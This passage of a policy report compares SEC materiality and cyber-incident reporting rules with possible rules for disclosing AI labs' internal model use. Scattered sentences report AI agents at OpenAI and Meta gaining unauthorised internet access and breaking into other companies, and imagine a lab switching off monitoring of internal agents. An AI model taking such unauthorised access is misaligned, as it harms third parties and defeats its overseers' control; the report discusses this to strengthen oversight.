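The SEC can change these duties without changing the definition of "material", which comes from the Supreme Court. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, invited public comment on revising Regulation S-K, the disclosure rules that include Item 303. He wanted the rules to draw out material information and stop requiring immaterial information. Such a revision could reduce what companies must report.

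### Small errors in company accounts

Accountants face a similar bright-line problem when deciding whether an error in a company's accounts is large enough to correct. Many came to use 5 percent as a rule of thumb, and tended to treat an error as immaterial if it changed profit by less than that.

The SEC's staff responded in 1999 with Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99. Such bulletins explain how the staff interprets the rules, and although they aren't binding law, companies and auditors take them seriously. The staff had no objection to using 5 percent as a first step, but wanted the analysis to go further because a small error can change what investors conclude about a company.

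Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share and it actually earns 99 cents. An error that adds one cent is only about 1 percent of profit, but it hides the fact that the company missed expectations. Similarly, a tiny error may turn a small loss into a small profit. The bulletin gives several other circumstances in which a small misstatement may well be material:

- It masks a change in earnings or another trend.
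- It concerns a part of the business that the company has identified as especially important.
- It affects whether the company complies with regulations, loan agreements or other contracts.
- It increases managers' pay, for instance by triggering a bonus.
- It conceals an unlawful transaction.

The staff also distinguished errors in items a company can measure precisely from errors in estimates, which are bound to be somewhat wrong, and warned managers against making small, deliberate misstatements to smooth earnings. Falsifying a number suggests that managers expect investors to care about it. The court reasoned similarly about the insiders at Texas Gulf Sulphur.

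Many of these factors concern whether a small change moves the company past some other threshold. Similarly, a 1 percent improvement in an AI model's performance on a test of hacking ability is minor unless it takes the model past the point at which the lab's own safety policy requires stronger security.

Bulletin 99 did not settle how to measure errors that build up over time. Companies used two methods, which could produce very different results. The *rollover* method counts only the error in the current year's profit. The *iron curtain* method counts the whole error on the balance sheet at the end of the year, regardless of when it arose.

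If a company should report a profit of $50 million every year but forgets to record $2 million of expenses each time, it overstates its annual profit by $2 million, and the liability missing from its balance sheet keeps growing.

| Year | Rollover: error in this year's profit | As a share of $50 million | Iron curtain: total error on the balance sheet | As a share of $50 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
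| 1 | $2 million | 4% | $2 million | 4% |
| 2 | $2 million | 4% | $4 million | 8% |
| 3 | $2 million | 4% | $6 million | 12% |
| 4 | $2 million | 4% | $8 million | 16% |
| 5 | $2 million | 4% | $10 million | 20% |

Under the rollover method, the error stays below 5 percent forever. The iron curtain method passes 5 percent in the second year.

The iron curtain method can also miss errors. Suppose that in year 5 the company discovers the mistake and records all $10 million of expenses at once. The balance sheet is now correct, so the iron curtain method shows no error. But only $2 million of those expenses belong to year 5, so the company has understated that year's profit by $8 million, or 16 percent. The rollover method does detect this error.

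In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108 (2006), the staff told companies to use both methods. A company has to correct its accounts if either method shows a material error after the company has also considered the qualitative factors.

This is a good model for AI disclosure. A developer could compare each internal system with both the previous version and the last version it reported. Comparing it with the last reported version catches a long series of small upgrades. The comparison with the previous version is also needed because the other can miss temporary changes. For example, if a lab switches off the monitoring of its internal agents for three weeks in the middle of a quarter and then restores it, the system looks the same at the end of the quarter as at the beginning.

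### When the reader is a safety regulator

In all the securities cases, materiality depends on what a reasonable investor would consider important, and investors mainly care about what their shares are worth. *The Two Faces of Materiality* (2013) traces two definitions of materiality to *Basic*, and the opinion does contain two ideas that a fact can satisfy separately. The first is that a material fact matters to a reasonable investor. The second, which the Court used for a different part of the case, is that material information affects the market price. Under either definition, harm to people outside the company counts only to the extent that it hurts the company through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

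Judging a risk by its expected effect on a large AI company's value can make a catastrophe look small. Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk can involve just over $1 billion in damage. A developer worth $500 billion that caused that much damage and paid for all of it would lose about 0.2 percent of its value. If the chance of this happening were 1 percent, the expected loss would be 0.002 percent, or a fifth of a cent on a $100 share. Very few investors would care about that loss, but a safety regulator should care about a 1 percent chance of what state law defines as a catastrophe.

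The gap between the two readers grows with larger disasters, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If the same company caused $10 trillion of damage, at least $9.5 trillion would fall on other people. An investor weighing probability against magnitude would leave those losses out.

Investors and regulators would sometimes disagree about whether news of an internal model is good. A model that speeds up a lab's research is material to investors because it may increase profits. The company might well announce it, but the announcement would be about productivity, while a regulator would want to know what the model can access and who checks its work.

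A regulator can also handle more information than a typical shareholder. It can employ specialists, ask follow-up questions and keep the answers confidential. So the Supreme Court's reason for choosing "would" over "might" in *TSC* is weaker here, and a safety law could reasonably use "might". It shouldn't set the threshold much lower than that, because an agency with a small staff can also receive more reports than it can review.

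Replacing the investor with the public fixes the problem of who bears the harm, but it makes probability and magnitude harder to weigh. If a possible disaster would cause $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion at a probability of 1 in 10,000 and $100,000 at 1 in 100 million. Nobody has the data to reliably distinguish those probabilities for an AI system that has never caused a disaster. A threshold based on expected harm would therefore depend almost entirely on an estimate, most likely the developer's own. The regulator could avoid this by requiring disclosure whenever the possible harm is that large, regardless of probability, but then developers would have to report every use of a sufficiently capable model.

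*Basic* suggests a more practical approach. The Supreme Court told courts to look for board resolutions, instructions to banks and actual negotiations, all of which leave records, rather than asking companies to calculate the probability of a merger. For internal AI, a regulator could check whether a lab has given a system access to training code, removed a safeguard, restricted which employees may use the system, or paused work to improve security. These actions show that something important has changed, and an inspector can verify them, although they don't give the probability of a catastrophe and some are signs of caution.

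Verification matters more for disclosing internal AI use than in securities law, where bad news tends to come out eventually. Mergers close, mines open and share prices fall, and then investors ask what the company knew and when. Moab, for example, sued after a 41 percent drop in the share price. If a lab runs a dangerous system for a year and avoids harm by luck, there is no such drop, so outsiders may never learn that it had something to report.

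## The US rule on reporting material cyber incidents to investors

Since December 2023, public companies in the United States have had to report material cyber incidents to investors under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. They must judge quickly how much an event matters when outsiders may not know it happened. A lab would have to make the same kind of judgment for a material-change report on its internal AI use.

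In 2011 and 2018, the SEC published guidance on disclosing cyberattacks, but companies still disclosed them inconsistently, mostly in annual reports and with varying detail. The SEC (2023) concluded that companies were reporting too little. It adopted Item 1.05 in July 2023 after receiving more than 150 comment letters on its draft.

### From discovery to filing

The first condition for reporting is a "cybersecurity incident". JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity* gives the definition as an unauthorised event on or through information systems that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information on them. A series of related events also counts. If one attacker makes ten trivial break-ins, the company has to consider them together. The same applies when several attackers exploit one flaw.

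The SEC's draft went further and would have made companies report small incidents once they became material in total, without specifying that the incidents had to be related. Companies replied that they suffer too many attacks to track every minor one, and the SEC dropped the idea. An AI rule meant to catch many small upgrades would face a milder version of this problem, because successive upgrades to one system are easy to recognise as related.

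The rule covers only incidents that the company itself experiences, including those on a supplier's system. When Meta's model broke into another company in 2026, that company would have had to assess the incident if it was public. Meta would have had to do so only if the episode also endangered its own systems or data.

The company must then decide whether the incident is material, in the Supreme Court's sense of the word. It has no fixed number of days for this, but must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The draft had said "as soon as reasonably practicable", which companies feared would force them to decide before they knew enough. The SEC gave some examples of what would be unreasonable:

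- A board committee normally decides on materiality, and the company puts off its meeting beyond the usual time.
- The company rewrites its response procedures during an attack to allow more time for assessing severity.
- The company knows that intruders reached its most important systems, but waits until it has established the full extent of the damage.

Some commenters wanted a fixed threshold instead, such as a cost above a set percentage of revenue. The SEC refused because a theft of customer records can seriously harm a company's reputation without crossing any financial threshold.

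Once a company decides that an incident is material, it has four business days to file. It must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact. It may leave out technical details about its systems, weaknesses and planned response if disclosing them would make the problem harder to fix. The SEC removed three items from its draft list: whether the incident is continuing, whether the company has fixed it, and whether the attacker took or changed data. A company has to mention these only if they are material.

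Suppose a retailer's security team discovers an intruder on Monday 2 March 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Effect on the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 2 March | The security team discovers the intruder | The company must judge materiality without unreasonable delay, but has no filing date yet |
| Thursday 5 March | Investigators find that the intruder copied the customer database | Still no filing date, though the company may already know enough to decide |
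| Tuesday 10 March | Executives decide that the incident is material | The four business days start |
| Monday 16 March | The company files its Form 8-K | Last day to file |
| Thursday 26 March | The company works out the cost of lost sales, which its first filing had listed as unknown | Another four business days start |
| Wednesday 1 April | The company files an amended Form 8-K | Last day to amend |

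The retailer files two weeks after discovering the intruder and is on time. If the four business days had run from discovery, the filing would have been due on Friday 6 March. If the executives had met on 24 March instead of 10 March, it would have been due on 30 March. The SEC could call the later meeting an unreasonable delay, but to prove that, it would need to know what the executives had learned by 10 March and how quickly they usually meet.

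The US Attorney General can postpone the filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first postponement lasts up to 30 days and the second up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a third can add up to 60 days, but only for national security. For the retailer, the maximum postponements would move the deadline from 16 March to 15 April, then 15 May, then 14 July. The SEC can grant more time by a special order. In 2024, the Justice Department postponed AT&T's disclosure that hackers had stolen customers' call records.

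### What companies have filed

The law firm Debevoise tracks the filings, and its *Lessons Learned* (2025) covers the 26 companies that reported an incident under Item 1.05 in roughly the first year. Nine of them stated a material impact, seven in their first filing and two in an amendment. The other 17 identified no material impact, even though Item 1.05 is for material incidents.

Some of these companies were probably filing early to be safe. V.F. Corporation, for example, reported an attack in December 2023 and said it had not yet determined whether the attack was reasonably likely to materially affect its finances. The SEC's staff asked it to disclose all material impacts, including any on its reputation and supplier relations. The company amended its filing in January 2024 and added no material impacts.

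In May 2024, SEC staff tried to stop companies from over-reporting incidents under Item 1.05. Gerding (2024), who then ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, advised companies in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material. Gerding suggested reporting immaterial or undecided incidents under another heading, such as Item 8.01, which is voluntary and covers "other events", because investors might confuse trivial incidents with serious ones if all of them appeared under Item 1.05. A footnote adds that a company that files under Item 8.01 before deciding whether an incident is material must still decide without unreasonable delay. If it finds the incident material, it has four business days to file again under Item 1.05.

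Companies followed the advice at once, as Debevoise's counts show.

| | Before the advice of 21 May 2024 | After it, to the end of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies reporting under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, companies that stated a material impact in their first filing | 2 | 5 |
| Companies reporting cyber incidents under Item 8.01 | 6 (from January) | 28 |

Companies reported about five incidents a month both before and after the advice, so it doesn't seem to have made them report less. The advice was a staff statement with no legal force, but it made the Item 1.05 label more informative. About one in eight Item 1.05 filings stated a material impact before the advice, and more than half did afterwards. That is a large change, though the numbers are small.

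Other counts also show more companies disclosing incidents under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K than under Item 1.05. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found 41 companies that had disclosed incidents on the form since April 2024, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. By May 2026, Debevoise's tracker listed 50 companies under Item 8.01 and 29 under Item 1.05, including five under both, according to ComplianceHub (2026). The totals are less certain. edgar.tools, which sells data from company filings, describes a set of 71 filings. Amendments may explain part of the gap, since one company can file many times. River Financial filed one report in June 2026 and amended it three times in five weeks, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from another data vendor.

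At least 45 of the 50 companies that used Item 8.01 had never filed under Item 1.05. Their incidents may have been minor, but some companies may have judged materiality too generously in their own favour or never reached a decision. An outsider can't tell, because the rule doesn't require a company to announce that it has judged an incident immaterial. Stryker, a medical equipment maker, disclosed an incident under Item 8.01 on 11 March 2026 and said it had "not yet determined" whether a material impact was likely. The next day it updated investors on the disruption to its operations under a third heading, Item 7.01. A company can therefore tell investors a good deal about an attack without having decided whether it is material, and the deadline for filing under Item 1.05 runs only from that decision.

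The staff also narrowed Item 1.05 in responding to a filing by AT&T. In July 2024 AT&T reported under Item 1.05 the theft of records covering nearly all its customers, but said it had not determined whether the incident was likely to have a material financial impact. AT&T argued that an incident could be material even without material impacts to disclose, and the staff disagreed. The staff's position seems too strict for a theft on this scale, and it fits poorly with Gerding's remark that a company may find an incident material before it knows the impact.

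### How quickly they filed

Among the 26 companies, the median gap between detecting an incident and reporting it was 4.5 business days, and nearly half filed within four business days of detection. These figures suggest that most companies that filed took little or no extra time to decide whether the incident was material. The gaps would probably be longer if companies were putting off that decision to delay reporting.

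Reporting may be slowing. The average gap was 5.45 business days among the first 11 filers, according to Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024), and 7.88 among all 26. If both averages measure the gap in the same way for the first 11, the other 15 averaged about 9.7 days. But one or two slow companies could account for the increase, and a company that waits until it has properly judged materiality is doing what SEC staff asked.

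The larger problem is that this evidence covers only companies that decided their incident was worth an Item 1.05 filing. It leaves out any company that spent four months deciding and then concluded that the incident was immaterial. Companies that did file must amend the filing within four business days of obtaining missing information, but they don't say when they obtained it, so outsiders can't check whether they met the deadline, as Greenberg Traurig's report notes (*National Law Review*, 2025).

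### Enforcement

By May 2026 the SEC had not brought a case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing, according to ComplianceHub. Its cyber disclosure cases involve earlier attacks and rely on general rules against misleading investors.

The best-known cases arose from the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020. Hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds' software updates and used it to reach many of the company's customers. In October 2024, four affected technology companies settled with the SEC over what they had told investors. Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000. The SEC found that Unisys had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that intruders had taken gigabytes of its data, and that Avaya had mentioned access to a limited number of emails but not to at least 145 files in its cloud storage.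 It also found that Check Point had described the risk only in generic terms, and that Mimecast had left out what kind of code the hackers stole and how many encrypted passwords and other credentials they had reached. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the settlements and questioned whether Item 1.05 was working.

Two months later the bank Flagstar agreed to pay $3.5 million over a 2021 attack. It had reported the attack under Item 8.01 and said it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information". According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that report that the attackers had taken customers' names, social security numbers and account balances. Debevoise highlights another finding, that Flagstar's procedures did not set out which factors made an incident material, who should decide, or how to record the decision. An AI lab with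 no such procedure could delay a report unintentionally.

The SEC had less success against SolarWinds itself. It sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the claims, including a novel claim that weak cybersecurity was a failure of internal accounting controls. He held that those controls exist to keep financial information accurate. He also dismissed the claims about the Form 8-K reports that SolarWinds filed just after discovering the attack, because those claims relied on hindsight. The main claim he allowed to proceed was for fraud, over a statement on the company's website that described its security practices before the attack. The SEC dropped the rest of the case before trial, in November 2025.

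In nearly all these cases, the SEC objected mainly to misleading statements rather than late disclosure. Item 1.05 is also lenient about late filing. A company that files late can still use a short registration form when it sells new securities, and it has limited protection from liability under Rule 10b-5. The SEC thought this fair because companies must judge materiality quickly. But a filing that turns out to be wrong creates more legal risk than one filed a week late, so a company's lawyers have a reason to wait for better information.

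### The case against the rule

Critics have objected since the first draft that early disclosure helps attackers. A public filing can alert an intruder that the company has noticed, which makes the intruder harder to remove, and it can attract other attackers. If the weakness lies in software from a shared supplier, one customer's filing may point attackers towards the rest. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, supported annual disclosure of how companies manage cyber risk but objected to making them announce incidents before containing them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures*. Others feared that companies would stop warning each other about threats, in case someone later used a warning as evidence that the company had known an incident was serious.

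The SEC replied that its final rule requires companies to disclose an incident's impact on the business, not technical details an attacker could use. It accepted that a filing alone might tip someone off, but considered the risk justified because some companies already disclosed attacks in progress, and because delay lets anyone who knows about an unannounced attack, including the attacker, trade on it at other investors' expense. Sharing information to warn other companies does not by itself mean that a company has judged an incident material.

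The SEC also rejected the main alternatives. Several commenters wanted the reporting period to start only when the company had contained the attack. Others wanted companies to disclose cyber incidents in their quarterly and annual reports instead. The SEC pointed out that, under quarterly reporting, a company that judged an attack material at the start of a quarter could report it at about the same time as a company that judged a similar attack material at the end. Investors in the first company would wait weeks or months longer.

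Other critics make the opposite complaint, that the filings contain too little information to be useful. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found far fewer filings than the rise in attacks would suggest, and described companies as quick to report but unwilling to give more than "the bare minimum" of detail. The filings lack detail partly because the SEC responded to the first complaint by cutting its list of required details to avoid helping attackers. A rule that requires disclosure only to the public can't easily satisfy both groups of critics.

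The filings do contain some useful details, though. Of the 26 companies in Debevoise's sample, 20 reported that someone had accessed or taken data, and 15 of those described the data in the first filing or an amendment. About two-thirds of the 26 reported disrupted operations. Investors also seem to react to the filings. edgar.tools found that share prices fell over the five trading days after 41 of 61 filings, and the median change across all 61 was minus 2.4 percent. Prices also move for unrelated reasons, so this is only weak evidence that the filings give investors new information.

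### Where the rule stands in late 2026

Item 1.05 still applies. Everything-PR's *Data Breach Disclosure Tracker* (2026), updated on 5 December, describes the item and its four-day deadline as current. Its opponents are still trying to remove it. In a 2025 *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*, banking and securities trade groups asked the SEC to rescind it. The petition also covers the equivalent duty for foreign companies.

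The SEC is now much friendlier to the petitioners' request than it was when it adopted the rule. Uyeda and Peirce voted against Item 1.05 in 2023. Under its present chairman, Paul Atkins, the agency proposed in May 2026 to rescind its climate disclosure rules (Venable, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026) and in November to overhaul its rules on executive pay (WilmerHale, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements*, 2026).

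The wider review of Regulation S-K, which the chairman opened in January with his *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), also covers cyber disclosure. According to BCLP's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*, one idea is to simplify Item 106, the annual description of how a company manages cyber risk, so that it doesn't shame companies into changing their practices. Item 1.05, which requires the incident reports, is part of Form 8-K, not Regulation S-K, so the SEC could reduce the annual description without changing the incident reports.

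### A clock that the company starts

When a disclosure deadline runs from the date a company decides that something is material, the company has an incentive to decide late. The quick filings under Item 1.05 don't refute this, because companies under cyberattack have other reasons to hurry. Customers notice when systems go down, criminals threaten to publish what they stole, and other laws may require the company to notify the people whose data it lost. A company that expects the news to come out anyway gains little by delaying its decision. A lab whose internal agents had quietly gained access to a training run would face none of these pressures, so the incentive to delay would matter more.

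If an AI law had copied Item 1.05, OpenAI could have met its deadline in the Hugging Face case despite what one of its teams had noticed in late May. If the company had judged the incident material on Monday 20 July, when it connected the break-in to its own agents, its report would have been due on Friday 24 July, three days after it went public. A regulator could argue that the company had delayed unreasonably, but only after learning what the team knew in May.

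An AI rule could start the clock at an event that leaves a dated record, such as the day staff first got access to a new model or the day a team logged an agent's unauthorised action. The company would still need time to work out what had happened, so the rule could give it a fixed number of days to judge materiality. A company still undecided after that would have to tell the regulator, whereas Item 1.05 doesn't require an undecided company to file anything.

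## Cyber rules that count users, hours and losses

The SEC refused to set a numerical threshold in Item 1.05, but other cyber regulators have set thresholds of 100,000 clients, 30 minutes of downtime or €100,000 in losses. Staff can check within hours whether an incident crosses such a threshold, and a regulator can check again later. These thresholds are difficult to apply to AI because they measure damage, and an internal model may raise risk without affecting customers or causing an outage.

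### Thresholds for EU financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must report "major" incidents in their computer systems, a term that the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines. The incident must affect critical services, such as systems that support an important function. It must also normally cross at least two of these six thresholds:

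| Criterion | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of financial counterparts; more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value; or any client or counterpart important enough to affect the firm's objectives or the market |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients with a material effect on the business |
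| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a system supporting a critical function |
| Geography | An impact in two or more member states |
| Data | A data loss that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

The two client thresholds suit firms of different sizes. A bank with 50,000 clients exceeds the 10 percent threshold when an incident affects 5,001 of them. At a bank with five million clients, 10 percent would be 500,000, so the fixed threshold of 100,000 applies first.

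Requiring a combination excludes incidents that are bad in only one way, such as an expensive server failure that no client notices. According to ESMA's *Final report on Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2024), the European financial regulators who drafted the thresholds required an effect on critical services to simplify the test, and adjusted the client thresholds to reduce the number of reports.

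Malicious intrusions are an exception. If an intruder gets into a critical system and data may be lost as a result, the incident is major without having to meet a second of the six thresholds. The regulation's preamble explains that many of the criteria might not capture an intrusion whose impact is still unknown.

### Thresholds for cloud companies and other digital providers

NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, covers many other sectors. For cloud companies, data centres, search engines, social networks and some similar businesses, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines which incidents are "significant". Here a single criterion is enough. Some apply to every company on the list:

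- a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower
- theft of the company's trade secrets
- a death, or considerable damage to someone's health
- a successful and apparently malicious break-in that could cause severe disruption

Other thresholds depend on the type of company. A cloud provider must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report if availability is limited for more than an hour for 5 percent of its EU users or one million of them, whichever is smaller. It must report a suspected malicious compromise of the service's data no matter how many users are affected.

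The regulation also covers incidents that were "capable of causing" the losses, thefts, deaths or injuries on the list. Its preamble gives the example of an intruder who takes up a position inside a network to disrupt it later. That counts as a significant incident even though no disruption has happened yet. It is probably the closest parallel in these rules to an AI agent that has gained access it shouldn't have and hasn't used it. But unlike the numerical thresholds, this test requires judgement, because someone has to decide what the intruder could have done.

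### Repeated incidents with one cause

Both EU regulations count small incidents together if they happen at least twice within six months and have the same apparent root cause. Under DORA, the combined incidents must meet the usual test for a major incident, and most firms must check for such patterns every month. Under the NIS2 regulation, only the financial losses count towards the total. Suppose a cloud provider with a turnover of €50 million loses €200,000 in January, €180,000 in March and €150,000 in May because of the same faulty configuration. No single loss reaches the €500,000 threshold, but the total of €530,000 does, so the provider must report in May.

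This rule is narrower than the SEC's abandoned plan to add up unrelated incidents, and much easier to follow. It would also suit AI agents, which can repeat the same mistake across thousands of runs. An AI version would have to count events instead of financial losses, since an agent's unauthorised action may cost nothing.

However, adding up incidents within one company does not reveal causes that several companies share. Anthropic and Meta both traced incidents in 2026 to the setup of tests involving the same outside company, Irregular. Only someone who received reports from both could have seen the connection.

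### US rules and the GDPR

The main US rule for critical infrastructure is still unfinished. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 will require companies to report serious incidents to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finalise them. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

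The proposed rule covers any organisation in 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector. As Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) explain in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, any one of four impacts would trigger a report:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
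- significant disruption to operations
- a significant compromise through a third party

CIRCIA's deadlines are numerical, but its main reporting trigger is a standard that requires judgment. The exception is a ransom payment, which is a factual event with a definite date.

The US bank regulators' 36-hour rule, adopted in 2021, also combines judgement with a numerical threshold. A bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that an incident has materially disrupted its business, or is reasonably likely to. The disruption must affect services to a material portion of customers, a business line whose failure would cause a material loss, or operations important to US financial stability. The bank judges what is "material" in each case. Its suppliers must warn it as soon as possible if an incident materially disrupts their service, or is likely to, for four hours or more.

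Under US health privacy rules (HIPAA), an organisation that discovers a breach of unsecured health data affecting 500 or more people must tell the federal health department within 60 days. It can report a smaller breach up to 60 days after the end of the calendar year. In either case, it must tell patients within 60 days of discovering the breach. The threshold therefore determines only how soon the government receives a report. An AI rule could work the same way, with large changes reported at once and small ones listed in the next periodic report. If a company wrongly classified a change as small, the regulator would still learn of it, but later.

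The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no minimum number of people affected for a breach to be reportable. An organisation must notify its data regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Leaking one patient's HIV status could therefore require a report, while losing a well-encrypted laptop with 100,000 records might not. Organisations must also keep a record of every breach, including those they decide not to report, so that the regulator can check their decisions. This record-keeping duty, which Item 1.05 lacks, may be the GDPR's most useful feature for AI disclosure.

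The 72-hour rule still applies, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had yet to agree its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

### A short notice before the full report

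A company rarely understands an attack on the first day, so several of these rules split the report into stages. DORA requires a firm to send an initial notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, according to Springlex's *Article 5 Time limits for the initial notification* (2025). An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report on causes and remedies within a month after that. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. The GDPR lets organisations supply information in phases, and CISA plans to accept supplementary reports.

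Staged reporting makes short deadlines reasonable because the first notice can contain little detail. DORA's second clock reduces the benefit of delaying classification but doesn't remove it, because a firm that first considers an incident minor and reclassifies it days later still gets four hours from the new classification.

Each of these clocks needs a definition of awareness. Under the NIS2 regulation, a company is aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred, after a timely initial assessment. HIPAA is much stricter and treats a breach as discovered on the first day that any employee or agent, other than the person responsible, knew about it or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under a definition like HIPAA's, OpenAI's clock would have started in late May 2026, when one of its teams first noticed unauthorised activity by the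 company's AI agents.

### One breach under six rules

Suppose a company has one million customers, all in one country, and annual revenue of €50 million. At 09:00 on Monday 5 October 2026 its staff detect an intruder in the system that runs customer accounts. The intruder copies the personal records of 60,000 customers and locks those customers out for 90 minutes. The attack costs the company €300,000. By 15:00 the staff are sure what has happened and how serious it is.

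| If the company is | Does the breach trigger a report? | Who must hear, and by when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An EU bank (DORA) | Yes, because an intruder reached data in a critical system | Financial regulator by 19:00 on Monday, again within 72 hours of that notice, and a month later; clients without undue delay if it affects their financial interests |
| An EU cloud provider (NIS2) | Yes, because of the malicious data theft, and because 6% of users lost access for over an hour | National cyber authority by 15:00 on Tuesday, by 15:00 on Thursday, and a month later |
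| Either of these, as a holder of personal data (GDPR) | Yes, unless the records are harmless | Data regulator by 15:00 on Thursday; customers without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
| A large US power company (CIRCIA) | Probably, once the rule is in force | Nobody under CIRCIA yet; under the pending rule, CISA by 15:00 on Thursday |
| A US bank (36-hour rule) | Probably not, since 94% of customers noticed nothing | Nobody under this rule; if the bank judged the disruption material, its regulator by 03:00 on Wednesday |
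| A US hospital group (HIPAA) | Yes, if the records contain unsecured health data on 500 or more people | Patients, the health department and, if more than 500 live in one state, local media by 4 December |

The first government notice could arrive ten hours after detection or 60 days after it. (The US bank is not entirely free to stay silent, because older guidance expects banks to tell their regulator about thefts of sensitive customer data.)

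If a faulty software update had caused the same 90-minute lockout at the same cost, with no data exposed, the EU bank would probably have had nothing to report. The €300,000 loss crosses one DORA threshold, but 6 percent of clients and 90 minutes of downtime are both below theirs. If the lockout had lasted two hours and one minute, the incident would have counted as major. A fixed cutoff like this is easy to enforce, but firms can also easily aim to stay just under it. The cloud provider would have had to report the 90-minute lockout anyway, because its thresholds are 5 percent of users and one hour of downtime.

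### Too many reports and too few

Some regulators think they receive too many reports. In September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect, a deputy head of the UK's data regulator said its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach didn't need reporting. He said some organisations were over-reporting to be transparent or because they thought they had to report everything. In February 2026, the EU's data protection bodies backed the higher GDPR threshold and said it would cut organisations' paperwork without affecting the protection of personal data (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), which implies that many current reports achieve little. Their opinion deserves some weight because it comes partly from the authorities that read the reports, although a higher threshold would also reduce those authorities'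 work.

The evidence on CIRCIA is weaker because nobody has yet filed a report under it. According to Fein and colleagues, several participants at CISA's public meetings in June 2026 warned that the proposed triggers would flood the agency with low-value information. CISA repeatedly asked them to suggest objective criteria instead.

Overlapping rules also produce extra reports. The EU bank in the example has to report one breach to two authorities on two timetables. The Council of the EU's draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) acknowledges that the EU's incident rules cause unnecessary duplication. A lab could face the same duplication under state, federal and EU AI laws.

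Under-reporting is much harder to measure, since a regulator can't count reports that never arrive. The FBI could measure it among victims of the ransomware gang Hive only because it had spent seven months secretly inside the gang's network, where it could see the attacks for itself. In January 2023 it said that only about 20 percent of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. Many of them may have had no legal duty to report, so the figure doesn't show how often companies break reporting rules. Just as the FBI needed access to Hive's network, a regulator of internal AI would need some access to a lab's own logs to learn how much the lab's reports leave out.

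### What carries over to internal AI

The numbers that cyber rules rely on most are the ones that suit internal AI worst.

| Measure in the cyber rules | Equivalent for an AI system used internally |
| --- | --- |
| Customers affected | Usually zero; a lab could count staff or agents with access, but the total reveals little about danger |
| Hours of outage | Usually zero; hours in which agents ran without working monitoring would be more relevant |
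| Financial loss | Often negligible, and a risky system may even save money |
| Access to critical systems | A close match: training code, model weights and monitoring tools |
| Data stolen or altered | A close match for weights and training data |
| Repeated incidents with one cause | A close match, if the rule counts events instead of losses |

A rule that counted customers, downtime or losses would probably have missed the unauthorised internet access by OpenAI's agents in May 2026. A rule triggered by unauthorised access would have covered it, provided that the rule did not also require malice. DORA's exception for intrusions requires "malicious" access, and NIS2's requires "suspectedly malicious" access. An AI rule should require only that nobody had authorised the access, because an agent may use valid credentials and its developer may be unable to establish what it was trying to do.

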